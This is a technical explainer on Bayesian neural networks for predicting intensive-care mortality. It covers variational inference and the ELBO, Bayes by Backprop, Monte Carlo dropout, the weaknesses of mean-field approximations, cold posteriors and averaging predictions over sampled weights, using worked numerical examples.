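# Bayesian Neural Networks in Clinical Prediction: Variational Inference, Uncertainty Propagation and Calibration

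## Clinical risk prediction when the model itself is uncertain

A Bayesian neural network gives each of its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, a probability distribution instead of a single value. For a given patient, it can produce both a predicted risk and a measure of how much that risk would change under other weights that fit the training data about as well. This measure is appealing in medicine because clinicians act on predictions for one person at a time, but it is harder to check. Papers use "well calibrated" in at least three different senses, and a network can be well calibrated in one sense but not in the others.

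### A network that predicts death in intensive care

*Deployment of a Robust and Explainable Mortality Prediction Model* (Epifano, Glass and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that uses measurements from the first day of intensive care to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. The data came from two public databases: MIMIC-III, from a Boston hospital, and eICU, from intensive care units across the United States. Together they provided nearly 200,000 records, about 8% of them for patients who died. Statistical screening cut about 200 candidate inputs to 20, and clinicians picked 12 of those: blood lactate, mechanical ventilation, the three parts of the Glasgow Coma Scale (a bedside score of consciousness), albumin, age, creatinine, a clotting test, white cell count, blood urea nitrogen and mean arterial pressure.

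The 12 numbers enter a first layer of units. Each unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. The next layer does the same with the first layer's outputs. The Bayesian version of the network had three such layers, of 31, 93 and 94 units, with roughly 12,000 weights in total, a tiny number by current standards.

What comes out of the last layer is a score z that can be any real number. The sigmoid function turns it into a probability:

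σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score of −0.85, for instance, becomes a risk of about 0.30. Where there are several possible outcomes, the softmax function converts their scores to probabilities. It divides the exponential of each outcome's score by the sum of all the exponentials, so the results are positive and add up to one. With only two outcomes, death and survival, the softmax probability of death is the sigmoid of the death score minus the survival score.

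Training searches for weights that make the recorded outcomes probable. If the network predicts a 0.30 risk of death for a patient, that patient's record contributes log 0.30 if the patient dies and log 0.70 if the patient survives. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts all the weights to increase the sum of these contributions over all patients. An ordinary network ends up with one set of weights, and its predictions don't account for other possible sets.

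### What a risk of 30% leaves out

A predicted risk of 0.30 describes how often an outcome is expected among similar patients. In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) suggest how a doctor might explain it: of 100 people with the same characteristics, the model leads us to expect 30 deaths. The explanation would be the same whether the training data included ten thousand such people or two. Dera, Bouaynaya and colleagues (2021) point out in *PremiUm-CNN* that people often mistake a softmax output for a measure of confidence. Networks can give very high softmax values to the wrong class when an input is far from anything in the training data.

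Riley and colleagues illustrate the gap with CRASH, a regression model for patients with traumatic brain injury. For one hypothetical 54-year-old, it gives a 0.59 risk of death or severe disability at six months, with a 95% interval from 0.477 to 0.693. Every value in that interval is a high risk. If the interval had run from 0.081 to 0.891, the model would have been nearly useless for that person.

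Neural networks that perform almost identically overall can predict very different risks for the same patient. In *Analyzing the Role of Model Uncertainty for Electronic Health Records*, Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues (2019) trained 200 networks to predict in-hospital death on MIMIC-III, changing only the random seed. On test patients, the networks' AUROC, the usual measure of how well a model ranks patients, averaged 0.862 with a standard deviation of 0.003, and their predicted risks were close to observed death rates. Yet for some patients the 200 predictions spread over as much as 57.5 percentage points. When the researchers gave each network a cut-off that would catch 70% of deaths, some patients fell above it in many networks and below it in many others. A hospital that trained only one network and chose it on its overall scores would not have seen this disagreement.

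Averaging the 200 predictions does not solve this problem. Suppose every plausible set of weights gives patient A a risk of 0.30, while half of them give patient B a risk of 0.05 and the other half give 0.55. Both patients have an average risk of 0.30, so telling them apart requires keeping the distribution of risks as well as its mean.

### Bayes' rule for weights

The Bayesian approach gets that distribution of risks from a distribution over weights. Write w for all the weights together, D for the training data, x for a patient's measurements and y for the outcome. Bayes' rule is then

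p(w|D) = p(D|w) p(w) / p(D)

The prior, p(w), describes which weights are plausible before seeing any data. A common choice is a normal distribution centred on zero for each weight. The likelihood, p(D|w), is the probability of the recorded outcomes given one set of weights, which ordinary training also tries to increase. The posterior, p(w|D), is the distribution over the weights after seeing the training data. Dividing by p(D), called the evidence, makes the posterior integrate to one.

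For a new patient, the prediction is an average over the posterior:

p(y|x,D) = ∫ p(y|x,w) p(w|D) dw

Here p(y|x,w) is the risk that an ordinary network with weights w would output, and p(w|D) is the posterior probability of those weights. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, describe the integral as an ensemble of infinitely many networks, each weighted by its posterior probability.

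Averaging a model's outputs over its uncertain weights can change the predicted risk, because the sigmoid is curved and so the average output is not the output at the average weights. MacKay (1992), in *The Evidence Framework Applied to Classification Networks*, argued for averaging for this reason and found that this "moderation" of the outputs improved performance. The shift is usually small, and it need not be toward 0.5. In an example from Riley and colleagues, a fitted regression gives a man a 0.051 risk of prostate cancer, while the mean over the uncertainty distribution is 0.047. If he has decided to have a biopsy at a risk of 0.05 or above, he would have one based on the first estimate but not the second.

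Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a network of useful size. The numerator of Bayes' rule is easy to calculate for any single w by running the network over the training data and multiplying the likelihood by the prior. But both the evidence and the prediction require a sum over every possible w, and trying just ten values for each of 12,000 weights would take 10 to the power 12,000 runs. Some simple models have an exact solution. *The Language of Uncertainty*, a chapter of Yarin Gal's doctoral thesis, gives Bayesian linear regression as the standard case, where the prior is conjugate to the likelihood and the integral has a formula. No such formula exists for a neural network, because its weights sit inside nested nonlinear functions. For most networks there is also no efficient way to draw weights at random from the posterior. Practical methods therefore replace the posterior with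 a simpler distribution. Variational inference, the most common of these methods in this field, picks the closest member of a convenient family of distributions by maximising the evidence lower bound, or ELBO.

The ideas predate their clinical applications. MacKay's *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (1992) gave a workable method with error bars on both weights and outputs. In 1995 Neal, in *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, used simulation to sample from the posterior instead of fitting a normal distribution to its peak. Hinton and van Camp had proposed a variational method in 1993, but it went largely unused. In *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (2011), Graves attributed this to the difficulty of the integrals and estimated them by sampling, which made the approach usable for most kinds of network. Blundell and colleagues corrected a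 bias in Graves's gradients in 2015 and called their version Bayes by Backprop. With all of these variational methods, users still had to sample weights to estimate the uncertainty of a prediction. In 2019 Dera, Rasool and Bouaynaya, in *Extended Variational Inference for Propagating Uncertainty in Convolutional Neural Networks*, extended earlier work on simpler networks by using formulas to carry the mean and covariance of the weights through every layer. Epifano and colleagues use this method, called variational density propagation (VDP), in their network.

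### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty is one of two kinds of uncertainty in a prediction. It remains even if the network's weights are known, because outcomes vary among patients with the same inputs. For example, of two patients with identical values on all 12 inputs, one may recover while the other catches an infection in the second week and dies. The first-day measurements cannot show which patient will die, and even a network with perfect weights would give both the same risk. More records of similar patients would make the risk estimate of 0.30 more precise, but would not establish whether a particular patient will die.

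Few patients in the training data look like a 20-year-old with a severely abnormal clotting test, normal lactate and full consciousness, so many sets of weights fit the data equally well and give this patient very different risks. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from limited knowledge of the weights and that more data could reduce it. Riley and colleagues note that prediction models in general give less certain risks for people with uncommon combinations of characteristics. *Bayesian Modelling in Practice* (2019) describes a Bayesian network for mortality in intensive care, trained on MIMIC data. The network's uncertainty rose significantly on patients from outside the domain of the training set.

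Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either, depending on the type of model and the inputs. For example, if the hospital adds a thirteenth measurement that predicts infections, some of the uncertainty that was aleatoric no longer counts as aleatoric.

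A posterior over weights also covers only some of what a clinician would count as ignorance. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) divide epistemic uncertainty into estimation (a different sample of patients would give different parameters), model choice, and applicability (other hospitals measure things differently and treat different people). They trained 59,400 models of ovarian cancer risk, varying all of these, and applied every model to the same 100 patients. When only the training sample varied, the middle 95% of a patient's predicted risks spanned 0.22 on average with training sets of 400 patients and 0.04 with 10,000. When every source of uncertainty was included, the span was still 0.39 at 10,000, although average AUROC stayed at 0.92 to 0.93. The models were regressions and tree-based methods, the larger training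 sets were synthetic, and cancer was common in the sample, so the figures will not transfer to intensive care, but the same sources of uncertainty exist there. A Bayesian neural network with one design, one set of inputs and one source of data addresses estimation but very little of the uncertainty from model choice and applicability.

### Three meanings of "well calibrated"

Discrimination is the ability to rank patients who have the outcome above those who do not. AUROC measures it as the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration, in the strict sense, is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% die. Halving every risk predicted by a calibrated model makes the predictions too low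 but doesn't change the AUROC, because the ranking stays the same. If every patient is instead given the average risk of 8%, the predictions are calibrated but the AUROC is 0.5.

Calibration in this sense is a property of groups. Barreñada and colleagues state that it gives no information about the uncertainty of an individual patient's risk. The 200 networks in Dusenberry and colleagues' study support this, because each was well calibrated but their predictions for some patients differed widely.

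Calibration can also mean coverage, which requires a stated 95% interval to contain the true value in 95% of cases. Bayes' rule does not guarantee this when the posterior is an approximation or the model is wrong, so researchers have to check it. This is simple for a quantity like length of stay, because the true value is eventually recorded. It is harder for a risk of death, because researchers observe only whether the patient dies, not the underlying risk. Barreñada and colleagues argue that a truly individual risk does not even exist, because each patient belongs to countless groups and the risk depends on which group one picks. One way around this is to check coverage on simulated patients, whose risks the researcher has set.

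In the remaining usage, "well calibrated" concerns error ranking, meaning that the uncertainty score should be higher when the model is wrong. Epifano and colleagues concluded that their model was well calibrated to the data because its output variance across the training set was lower on average for correct predictions than for incorrect ones. The model was probably not well calibrated in the frequency sense. They had discarded many of the survivors before training to offset the rarity of deaths, and in cross-validation on eICU only about 20% of the patients whom the network classified as deaths died. If the cut-off was the usual 50%, these patients all had predicted risks above 50%. The network still ranked patients well, with an AUROC of 0.88 against 0.89 for its ordinary counterpart.

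Error ranking is also a fairly easy test to pass. Multiplying every variance by ten would not change the result. A classifier also makes most of its mistakes on patients near the cut-off, so a score that peaks there will tend to be higher for errors even if it contains no information about the weights.

Evidence for one of these properties is therefore not evidence for the others. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) reports an example on MIMIC-III, with 40,406 training patients and 44 inputs. A deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random starts, reached an AUROC of 0.929. It also had a better likelihood score than the paper's Bayesian network (0.300 against 0.433, where lower is better), though that score reflects both calibration and discrimination. The Bayesian network was better at identifying 5,357 newborns as unlike the adults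 in the training data. Only 1.1% of those newborns died, so a model could correctly flag them as unfamiliar and still be right about nearly all of them by predicting survival.

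## Learning a distribution over the weights

Variational inference most often uses a family of distributions in which every weight has its own normal distribution. A member of this family, written q(w), is therefore defined by a list of means and standard deviations. Training adjusts that list, instead of the weights themselves, to bring q as close as possible to the posterior. A few lines of algebra make this possible without computing the posterior, which q is meant to replace.

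### From the divergence to the ELBO

The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It averages the difference between two log densities over weights drawn from q:

KL(q(w) || p(w|D)) = E_q[log q(w) − log p(w|D)]

Here E_q means the average over draws from q, and the logarithms are natural. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. By Bayes' rule, log p(w|D) equals log p(D|w) + log p(w) − log p(D). Substituting this gives

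KL(q(w) || p(w|D)) = E_q[log q(w) − log p(w)] − E_q[log p(D|w)] + log p(D)

The average of log q(w) − log p(w) is itself a KL divergence, between q and the prior. Rearranging then gives

log p(D) = ELBO + KL(q(w) || p(w|D))

ELBO = E_q[log p(D|w)] − KL(q(w) || p(w))

Every term in the ELBO can be computed. The log evidence, log p(D), does not depend on q, so any change to q that raises the ELBO lowers the divergence from the posterior by the same amount, as Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015) point out in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*. Because a divergence cannot be negative, the ELBO cannot exceed the log evidence, hence the name "evidence lower bound".

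The term E_q[log p(D|w)] is the expected fit, the average log probability of the recorded outcomes when the weights are drawn from q. The other term penalizes q for differing from the prior. A model with one weight shows the trade-off. Suppose the prior is a standard normal and the data are one measurement, 1.0, equal to the weight plus noise of variance 1. The exact posterior is normal with mean 0.5 and variance 0.5, and the log evidence is −1.516. If q is the exact posterior, the fit is −1.294 and the divergence from the prior is 0.222, so the ELBO is also −1.516. Halving the variance of q to 0.25 improves the fit to −1.169, because fewer draws fit the measurement poorly, but doubles the divergence from the prior to 0.443. The ELBO falls by 0.097 to −1.612, and this drop equals the divergence between the narrower q and the posterior.

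Without the divergence term, then, the best q would have no spread. If the family contains only single points, maximising the ELBO reduces to ordinary training with a penalty on weights that the prior makes improbable. With a normal prior, that penalty is weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small. The fit term is a sum over patients, so it grows with the data, while the divergence from the prior stays the same for a given q. The prior therefore matters less as records accumulate.

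### Bayes by Backprop

A mean-field Gaussian treats the weights as independent and gives each one a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. A network with 12,000 weights, about the size of the mortality network of Epifano and colleagues, then needs 24,000 parameters. Allowing every pair of weights to be correlated would add about 72 million more, so independence is the usual choice.

Gradient descent requires the derivative of the loss with respect to μ and σ, but a random draw has no derivative. Reparameterisation solves this by writing the draw as w = μ + σε, where ε comes from a standard normal distribution. All the randomness is now in ε, which does not depend on μ or σ. With μ = 0.5, σ = 0.1 and a draw of ε = −1.2, the weight is 0.38. Raising μ by 0.01 raises the weight by 0.01, and raising σ by 0.01 lowers it by 0.012.

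One step of the algorithm that Blundell and colleagues call Bayes by Backprop goes as follows:

1. Draw a separate ε for every weight from a standard normal distribution.
2. Set each weight to w = μ + σε, with σ = log(1 + e^ρ). The algorithm stores ρ instead of σ, because ρ can take any value while a standard deviation must be positive.
3. Run the training records through the network with these weights and compute the loss, log q(w) − log p(w) − log p(D|w). On average over draws, this is the negative of the ELBO.
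4. Find the gradient of the loss with respect to each weight by ordinary backpropagation. Used as it is, it becomes the gradient for μ. Multiplied by ε/(1 + e^(−ρ)), it becomes the gradient for ρ. Each also gets a small extra term, because log q(w) depends on μ and ρ directly.
5. Move μ and ρ a small step against their gradients, then return to step 1 with new draws.

Training sets each weight's spread σ by balancing the fit to the data against the prior. Near a good solution, the misfit rises on both sides of μ, roughly as ½h(w − μ)², where h is the curvature. Random draws then add ½hσ² to the average misfit, which favours a small σ, while a standard normal prior favours σ = 1. The two balance at σ² = 1/(1 + h). A weight that the data constrain tightly, with h = 99, has σ = 0.1, while one that they barely constrain has h near zero and σ close to 1, its value under the prior.

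In practice each training step uses a small batch of records, so the divergence from the prior has to be divided among the batches. Graves gave each batch an equal share. Blundell and colleagues found that an unequal split worked well, with about half of the divergence assigned to the first batch of each pass through the data, a quarter to the second, and so on. This makes the prior dominate early in a pass and the data later.

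The method doubles the number of values to learn, and Blundell and colleagues report that each iteration took about twice as long as with dropout, a technique described below. The optimiser also does not always find the best member of the family. *The Curious Case of the Default Settings* (Andersen, Bersson and Broderick, 2026) tested three widely used software packages on a one-dimensional problem whose exact posterior was normal, so an exact match was possible. With its default settings, the package PyMC got the standard deviation wrong by about 5% and was still wrong after millions of iterations. Using more random draws per step or switching to the Adam optimiser removed the bias.

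### What one weight costs, and the choice of prior

For a normal q and a standard normal prior, the divergence has a formula, so there is no need to estimate it from draws:

KL = ½(σ² + μ² − 1 − log σ²)

With μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, this is ½(0.01 + 0.25 − 1 + 4.605), or about 1.93. Most of that comes from the small σ. Moving μ to zero would reduce the total by only 0.125, whereas widening σ to 0.2 would reduce it by 0.68. *Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) describes the term as weight decay on the means, with its strength set by the standard deviations.

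A penalty of 1.93 per weight adds up to about 23,200 over 12,000 such weights. If 8% of patients die, a network that gives everyone a risk of 8% has an average misfit of 0.279 per patient, and a perfect network has a misfit of zero. With 10,000 patients, using their measurements can therefore improve the total fit by at most about 2,800, much less than the penalty. The ELBO is higher if most weights stay close to the prior and contribute little beyond noise, which is one reason people alter the objective.

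Trained networks contain many dispensable weights. Blundell and colleagues ranked the weights of one network by |μ|/σ, the size of the mean relative to the spread, and set the lowest 95% to zero. The error rate on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, rose only from 1.24% to 1.29%.

That network used a different prior, a mixture of a wide and a very narrow normal distribution, both centred on zero, which lets most weights stay near zero and a few grow large. On MNIST, with 1,200 units per layer, the error was 2.04% under a plain normal prior and 1.32% under the mixture, compared with 1.36% for dropout and 1.88% for a network with no regularisation. The mixture has no simple KL formula, so step 3 of the algorithm estimates the divergence from the draw. Blundell and colleagues also tried learning the prior's settings by gradient descent and got worse results. The prior quickly adapted to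 the poor early weights and then kept the network near them.

A prior that looks reasonable for each weight can produce extreme network outputs. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, note that standard normal priors on a network with four hidden layers of 50 units give its output a standard deviation of about 1,000 before training. In a mortality model, the sigmoid would turn scores that large into risks of almost exactly 0 or 1 for nearly every patient. Foong and colleagues instead divide the prior variance by the number of inputs to each layer, which keeps the output at a reasonable scale.

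### Sampling activations instead of weights

Bayes by Backprop normally uses one draw of the weights for a whole batch of patients. All of them share the noise from that draw, so enlarging the batch does not average it out. Drawing separate weights for each patient would fix this, but a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units would then require a million random numbers per patient.

Kingma and colleagues noticed that the weights affect the loss only through the sums that enter each unit. If the weights are independent and normal, each sum is also normal. For inputs a_i, its mean is the sum of a_i μ_i and its variance is the sum of a_i² σ_i². For example, inputs of 2 and 1, with weight means of 0.5 and −0.3 and standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2, give a sum with mean 0.7 and variance 0.08. Local reparameterisation draws each sum directly from its distribution, which takes 1,000 random numbers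 per patient instead of a million and makes the gradients less noisy. VDP starts from similar formulas.

### Shrinking the KL term

Many implementations, including the one in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, multiply the KL term by a factor β below 1. This usually improves accuracy by keeping the prior from outweighing the data, but the spread of the learned distribution then no longer approximates that of the original posterior.

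Dividing the whole objective by β shows why. This restores the KL term to full strength and multiplies the fit term by 1/β, so β = 0.1 has the same effect as counting every patient ten times. In the one-weight example above, setting β = 0.1 moves the best q from a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71 to a mean of 0.91 and a standard deviation of 0.30, even though there is no new measurement to justify the added confidence.

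With the same change, the balance between curvature and prior gives σ² = β/(h + β). For the weight with h = 99, lowering β from 1 to 0.01 reduces σ from 0.1 to about 0.01. For weights that the data determine well, σ is roughly proportional to the square root of β.

A test of error ranking may not detect this, because its result does not depend on the overall scale of the uncertainty. But if the standard deviations are a tenth of the right size, intervals built from them will be ten times too narrow. Choosing β to maximise accuracy therefore gives no reason to trust the size of the epistemic uncertainty, and coverage needs a separate check.

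### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout sets randomly chosen units to zero at each training step, so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them. Normally users switch it off after training. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) proposed Monte Carlo dropout, which leaves it on, runs the same input through the network many times and uses the variation in the outputs as a measure of uncertainty.

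Gal and Ghahramani justified leaving dropout on at prediction time as variational inference with an unusual q. Their q multiplies each column of a layer's fixed weight matrix by a random variable that is either 0 or 1. Setting a column to zero removes one unit from the layer's inputs. Maximising the ELBO over such distributions involves estimating the fit with a random pattern of removed units for each record, which dropout training already does. They approximate the KL term by a penalty on squared weights, which is ordinary weight decay. By this argument, a network trained with dropout and weight decay is already an approximate Bayesian network, without twice the parameters or any retraining. They demonstrated the method on atmospheric carbon dioxide measurements from Hawaii. Far beyond the training period, a standard dropout network confidently predicted an absurd value. With dropout left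 on, the prediction was still absurd, but its uncertainty was large.

The method became popular in medical imaging, and Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) wrote *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* partly as a warning to that field. They object to the shape of q, which puts all of its probability on a finite set of points, made by setting some entries of one weight vector to zero. In a test with ten weights there were 1,024 such points, and none matched the weights that had generated the data, so q gave the true model zero probability. q has several peaks because of how dropout works, and would have them even if the true posterior had only one. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, had already found a related problem. The posterior gives zero probability to any finite set of points, while q puts all of its probability on such a set, so the KL divergence between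 them is undefined and there is strictly no ELBO to maximise.

Earlier work had avoided the undefined divergence either by blurring each point with a little noise or by placing both distributions on a fine grid. Hron and colleagues also proved that both methods lead to the same objective in the limit, after subtracting a constant that grows without bound but does not affect the choice of q. Dropout training therefore optimises a well-defined objective. However, that objective is no longer a lower bound on the evidence, and Hron and colleagues suggest this may be why users have to tune the prior's settings on held-out data.

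For a clinical user, the dropout rate is probably the bigger problem. Modelers usually set it by hand, often for accuracy, and it largely determines how much the outputs vary. With a fixed rate, a network can reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, which eventually ruins the fit, so training on more patients may not reduce the uncertainty. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) addressed this in *Concrete Dropout* by learning the rate along with the weights. They replaced the on-off variable with a smooth one that is nearly always close to 0 or 1, so gradients could pass through it. On synthetic data with known noise, the learned rates fell from about 0.5 with 10 data points to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and the epistemic uncertainty also fell.

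This answers the complaint about the rate but does not change the odd shape of q. Whether the shape matters depends on the predictions. Le Folgoc and colleagues' divergence is infinite for any set of isolated points, even one whose predictions are excellent, so an infinite value does not show that the predictions are poor. Foong and colleagues argue that an approximation should be judged by the distribution over outputs that it produces, and by that test both dropout and the mean-field Gaussian have a specific weakness.

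### What the mean-field family loses

Because KL(q||p) averages over draws from q rather than from the posterior, it penalises q heavily for putting probability where the posterior has almost none, but only mildly for missing regions where the posterior has plenty. When q cannot match the posterior's shape, it therefore tends to be too narrow, and if the posterior has several separate peaks, q tends to settle on one. Andersen and colleagues list the resulting underestimate of variances among the well-known limitations of variational inference.

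A mean-field Gaussian understates the variance of correlated weights. Creatinine and blood urea nitrogen, two of the inputs in Epifano and colleagues' network, both tend to rise when the kidneys fail. Data from such patients determine the sum of the two weights fairly well, but barely constrain how it is divided between them. Suppose each weight has a posterior variance of 1 and their correlation is −0.9. The posterior is then a long, narrow diagonal ridge. A mean-field Gaussian cannot represent the correlation, so the best one shrinks to fit inside the ridge, with a variance of 0.19 for each weight.

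If both of a patient's measurements are one unit above average, their contribution to the score is the sum of the weights. The true standard deviation of this contribution is 0.45, and the mean-field value is 0.62, which is slightly too high. If one measurement is one unit above average and the other one unit below, the contribution is the difference between the weights. Its true standard deviation is 1.95, but the mean-field value is still 0.62. The approximation therefore understates the uncertainty by a factor of three for the unusual patient, the kind of patient that epistemic uncertainty is supposed to identify.

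Foong and colleagues proved a related result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Suppose the training data form two clusters on opposite sides of the origin. At points between them that are closer to the origin, the output variance of a mean-field Gaussian cannot exceed the sum of the variances at the two clusters. For Monte Carlo dropout without dropped inputs, it cannot exceed the larger of the two. If the variance is low for both groups of patients, it must therefore also be low for everyone in between, including people unlike anyone in the training data. Changing the prior or optimiser cannot remove this limit, because it applies to every distribution in the family.

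The reason is easiest to see in dropout. With independent output weights, the output variance is a sum with one term per hidden unit: the variance of a weight times the square of that unit's activation. Each term curves upward, though it may be flat on one side, so the sum cannot have a hump in the middle. Correlated weights would add negative terms, which could produce one.

To check that the approximation was at fault, Foong and colleagues compared the mean-field and dropout networks with two references close to the exact posterior. The first was Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow method that simulates a particle moving over the posterior and, given enough time, visits each region in proportion to its probability. The second was a Gaussian process, the model that a Bayesian network becomes as its layers grow infinitely wide, which can be solved exactly. On data in two clusters, the references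 agreed closely, and both were much less certain between the clusters than at them. The mean-field and dropout networks were about as certain between the clusters as at them.

Adding layers removes the limit in theory. Foong and colleagues proved that with two hidden layers, both families contain members that can match any continuous mean and variance functions, but training did not find these members. Networks of every depth tested were often overconfident by a factor of ten between the clusters and somewhat underconfident at the clusters. In one experiment, training started from a q that already had the right uncertainty in the gap, and maximising the ELBO removed that uncertainty.

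They also tested the practical consequences on a ship-engine dataset with 14 inputs and 11,934 records. Each model began with five labelled records and then chose 50 more, each time taking the one it was least certain about. If a model's uncertainty estimates are useful, this should work better than choosing records at random. The table gives the error on held-out records, where lower is better.

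| Model | One hidden layer, random choice | One hidden layer, chosen by uncertainty | Four hidden layers, random choice | Four hidden layers, chosen by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process (exact inference) | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Mean-field Gaussian | 0.15 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

With one hidden layer, the approximate networks performed far worse when their uncertainty was used to choose records than when it was ignored. With four hidden layers, using the uncertainty made almost no difference. Selection based on the uncertainty of the mean-field network with one hidden layer repeatedly picked records at the edges of the data and missed whole clusters near the centre.

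Other work from the same period agrees about shallow networks but not about deep ones. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) also found that mean-field inference failed in the gaps, while the linearised Laplace approximation, a decades-old alternative, did much better. This method fits a correlated normal distribution around the best single set of weights and treats the network as linear nearby. The paper adds that the standard benchmark splits do not test for this failure, so good benchmark scores do not rule it out. *Liberty or Depth* (2020) argues that deep mean-field networks can be very expressive, and reports that uncertainty in the gaps did increase with depth, though less than under HMC. The disagreement comes partly from how success was measured. *Liberty or Depth* relied partly on accuracy in large image benchmarks, whereas Foong and colleagues compared predictions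 with near-exact inference on small regression problems. A network with a dozen clinical inputs is more like the small problems, although it usually has far more records.

### Cold posteriors

All of this assumes that a closer match to the exact posterior is worth having. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) cast doubt on that in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* Instead of fitting a q, they sampled weights with careful Markov chain Monte Carlo, the group of simulation methods to which HMC belongs. Averaging predictions over the Bayes posterior gave systematically worse results than a single network trained in the ordinary way. Results improved significantly when they sampled from a sharpened version:

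p_T(w|D) ∝ (p(D|w) p(w))^(1/T)

At temperature T = 1 this is the ordinary posterior, and below 1 it is a "cold" one. Wenzel and colleagues' main example was ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. The best temperatures were far below 1. Lowering the temperature resembles shrinking the KL term but also sharpens the prior. In the one-weight example, T = 0.1 leaves the mean at 0.5 and cuts the standard deviation from 0.71 to 0.22, while β = 0.1 changes both. Wenzel and colleagues asked why researchers should work on approximating the exact posterior more accurately if it predicts badly.

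Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) suggested in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* that cooling corrects for a mismatch between the prior and the data. Common priors imply that labels are noisy, but the labels in benchmarks like CIFAR-10 are very clean, and a second person's label for the same photograph would add little information. If they are right, the case for cooling is much weaker in mortality prediction. Outcomes there are noisy, so a second patient with identical inputs does add information, and a model that treats outcomes as nearly certain would be wrong. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) argued that adjusting the temperature can be a reasonable way to express doubt about the model, since nobody believes it is exactly right.

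A year later, *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) used much longer simulations. They ran HMC with the full training set at every step, which took far more computation than any normal training run. In these experiments, however, networks at T = 1 performed close to their best, and cooling sometimes made them worse. The paper attributes the cold posterior effect largely to data augmentation, which means training on flipped or cropped copies of each image. These copies are not independent records, so a likelihood that treats them as independent misdescribes the data. Gillis and Trappenberg treat the HMC simulations as the gold standard and note that approximations needing less computation often differ from them substantially.

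The HMC result suggests that cooling should rarely be necessary for a network trained on tables of measurements without augmentation. But both studies used benchmarks far from medicine, and the question remains open. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) still describes better performance below T = 1 as common and as a possible sign that the model or its prior is wrong.

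### Work since 2024

*Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) challenged the long-standing objection that variational training works poorly on large networks. Its optimiser, Improved Variational Online Newton (IVON), draws weights from a mean-field Gaussian at every step, as Bayes by Backprop does. But IVON computes each weight's variance from a running estimate of the curvature, much as in the balance σ² = 1/(1 + h) above, rather than learning the standard deviations by gradient descent. Adam, the standard optimiser, already stores a comparable second number for every weight, so IVON needs almost the same computing resources. IVON matched or outperformed Adam when training image networks and the language model GPT-2 from scratch, and gave better predictive uncertainty.

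IVON largely resolves the problem of extra computation, but it still treats the weights as independent. Richer families of distributions can represent correlations between them. Le Folgoc and colleagues propose an alternative to dropout that adds a limited number of shared directions to the mean-field Gaussian, along which many weights can vary together. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* builds each weight matrix from two thin random matrices, which produces correlations with fewer parameters. Another approach, variational Bayesian last layers (2024), keeps a distribution only over the final layer, where the predictive distribution can be calculated with a formula. Andersen and colleagues point out, however, that a richer family does not guarantee better estimates.

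In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg still rate deep ensembles as the gold standard for uncertainty. Networks trained from different random starts can settle at different peaks of the posterior, whereas a single mean-field Gaussian describes only the region around one peak.

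## Predicting by sampling weights and splitting the uncertainty

Training produces a distribution q over the network's weights. A patient's predicted risk is the network's output averaged over q. Monte Carlo prediction estimates this average from a limited number of random draws of the weights. The spread of the outputs across draws shows how much the predicted risk depends on the weights.

### Averaging over draws

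Draw a set of weights from q, run the patient's measurements through the network and record the predicted risk p_t. After T repetitions, the prediction is the average:

p̄ = (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_T) / T

The average has to be over probabilities, not over the scores that enter the sigmoid. If two draws give scores of −3 and 1, the risks are 0.05 and 0.73, with a mean of 0.39. Averaging the scores first gives −1, which corresponds to a risk of 0.27. The same procedure works with any method that supplies draws. With Monte Carlo dropout, each draw is a random pattern of removed units. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (Müller, Rögelein and Stache, 2026) uses networks that randomly skip whole blocks of layers.

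If the risks have a standard deviation of s across T draws, the sampling error of p̄ has a standard deviation of s/√T, so halving the error takes four times as many draws. For s = 0.10, the standard deviation of the error is 0.032 with 10 draws, 0.010 with 100 and 0.003 with 1,000. If the risks are roughly normal, the estimate of s itself is typically off by about 22% with 10 draws and 7% with 100.

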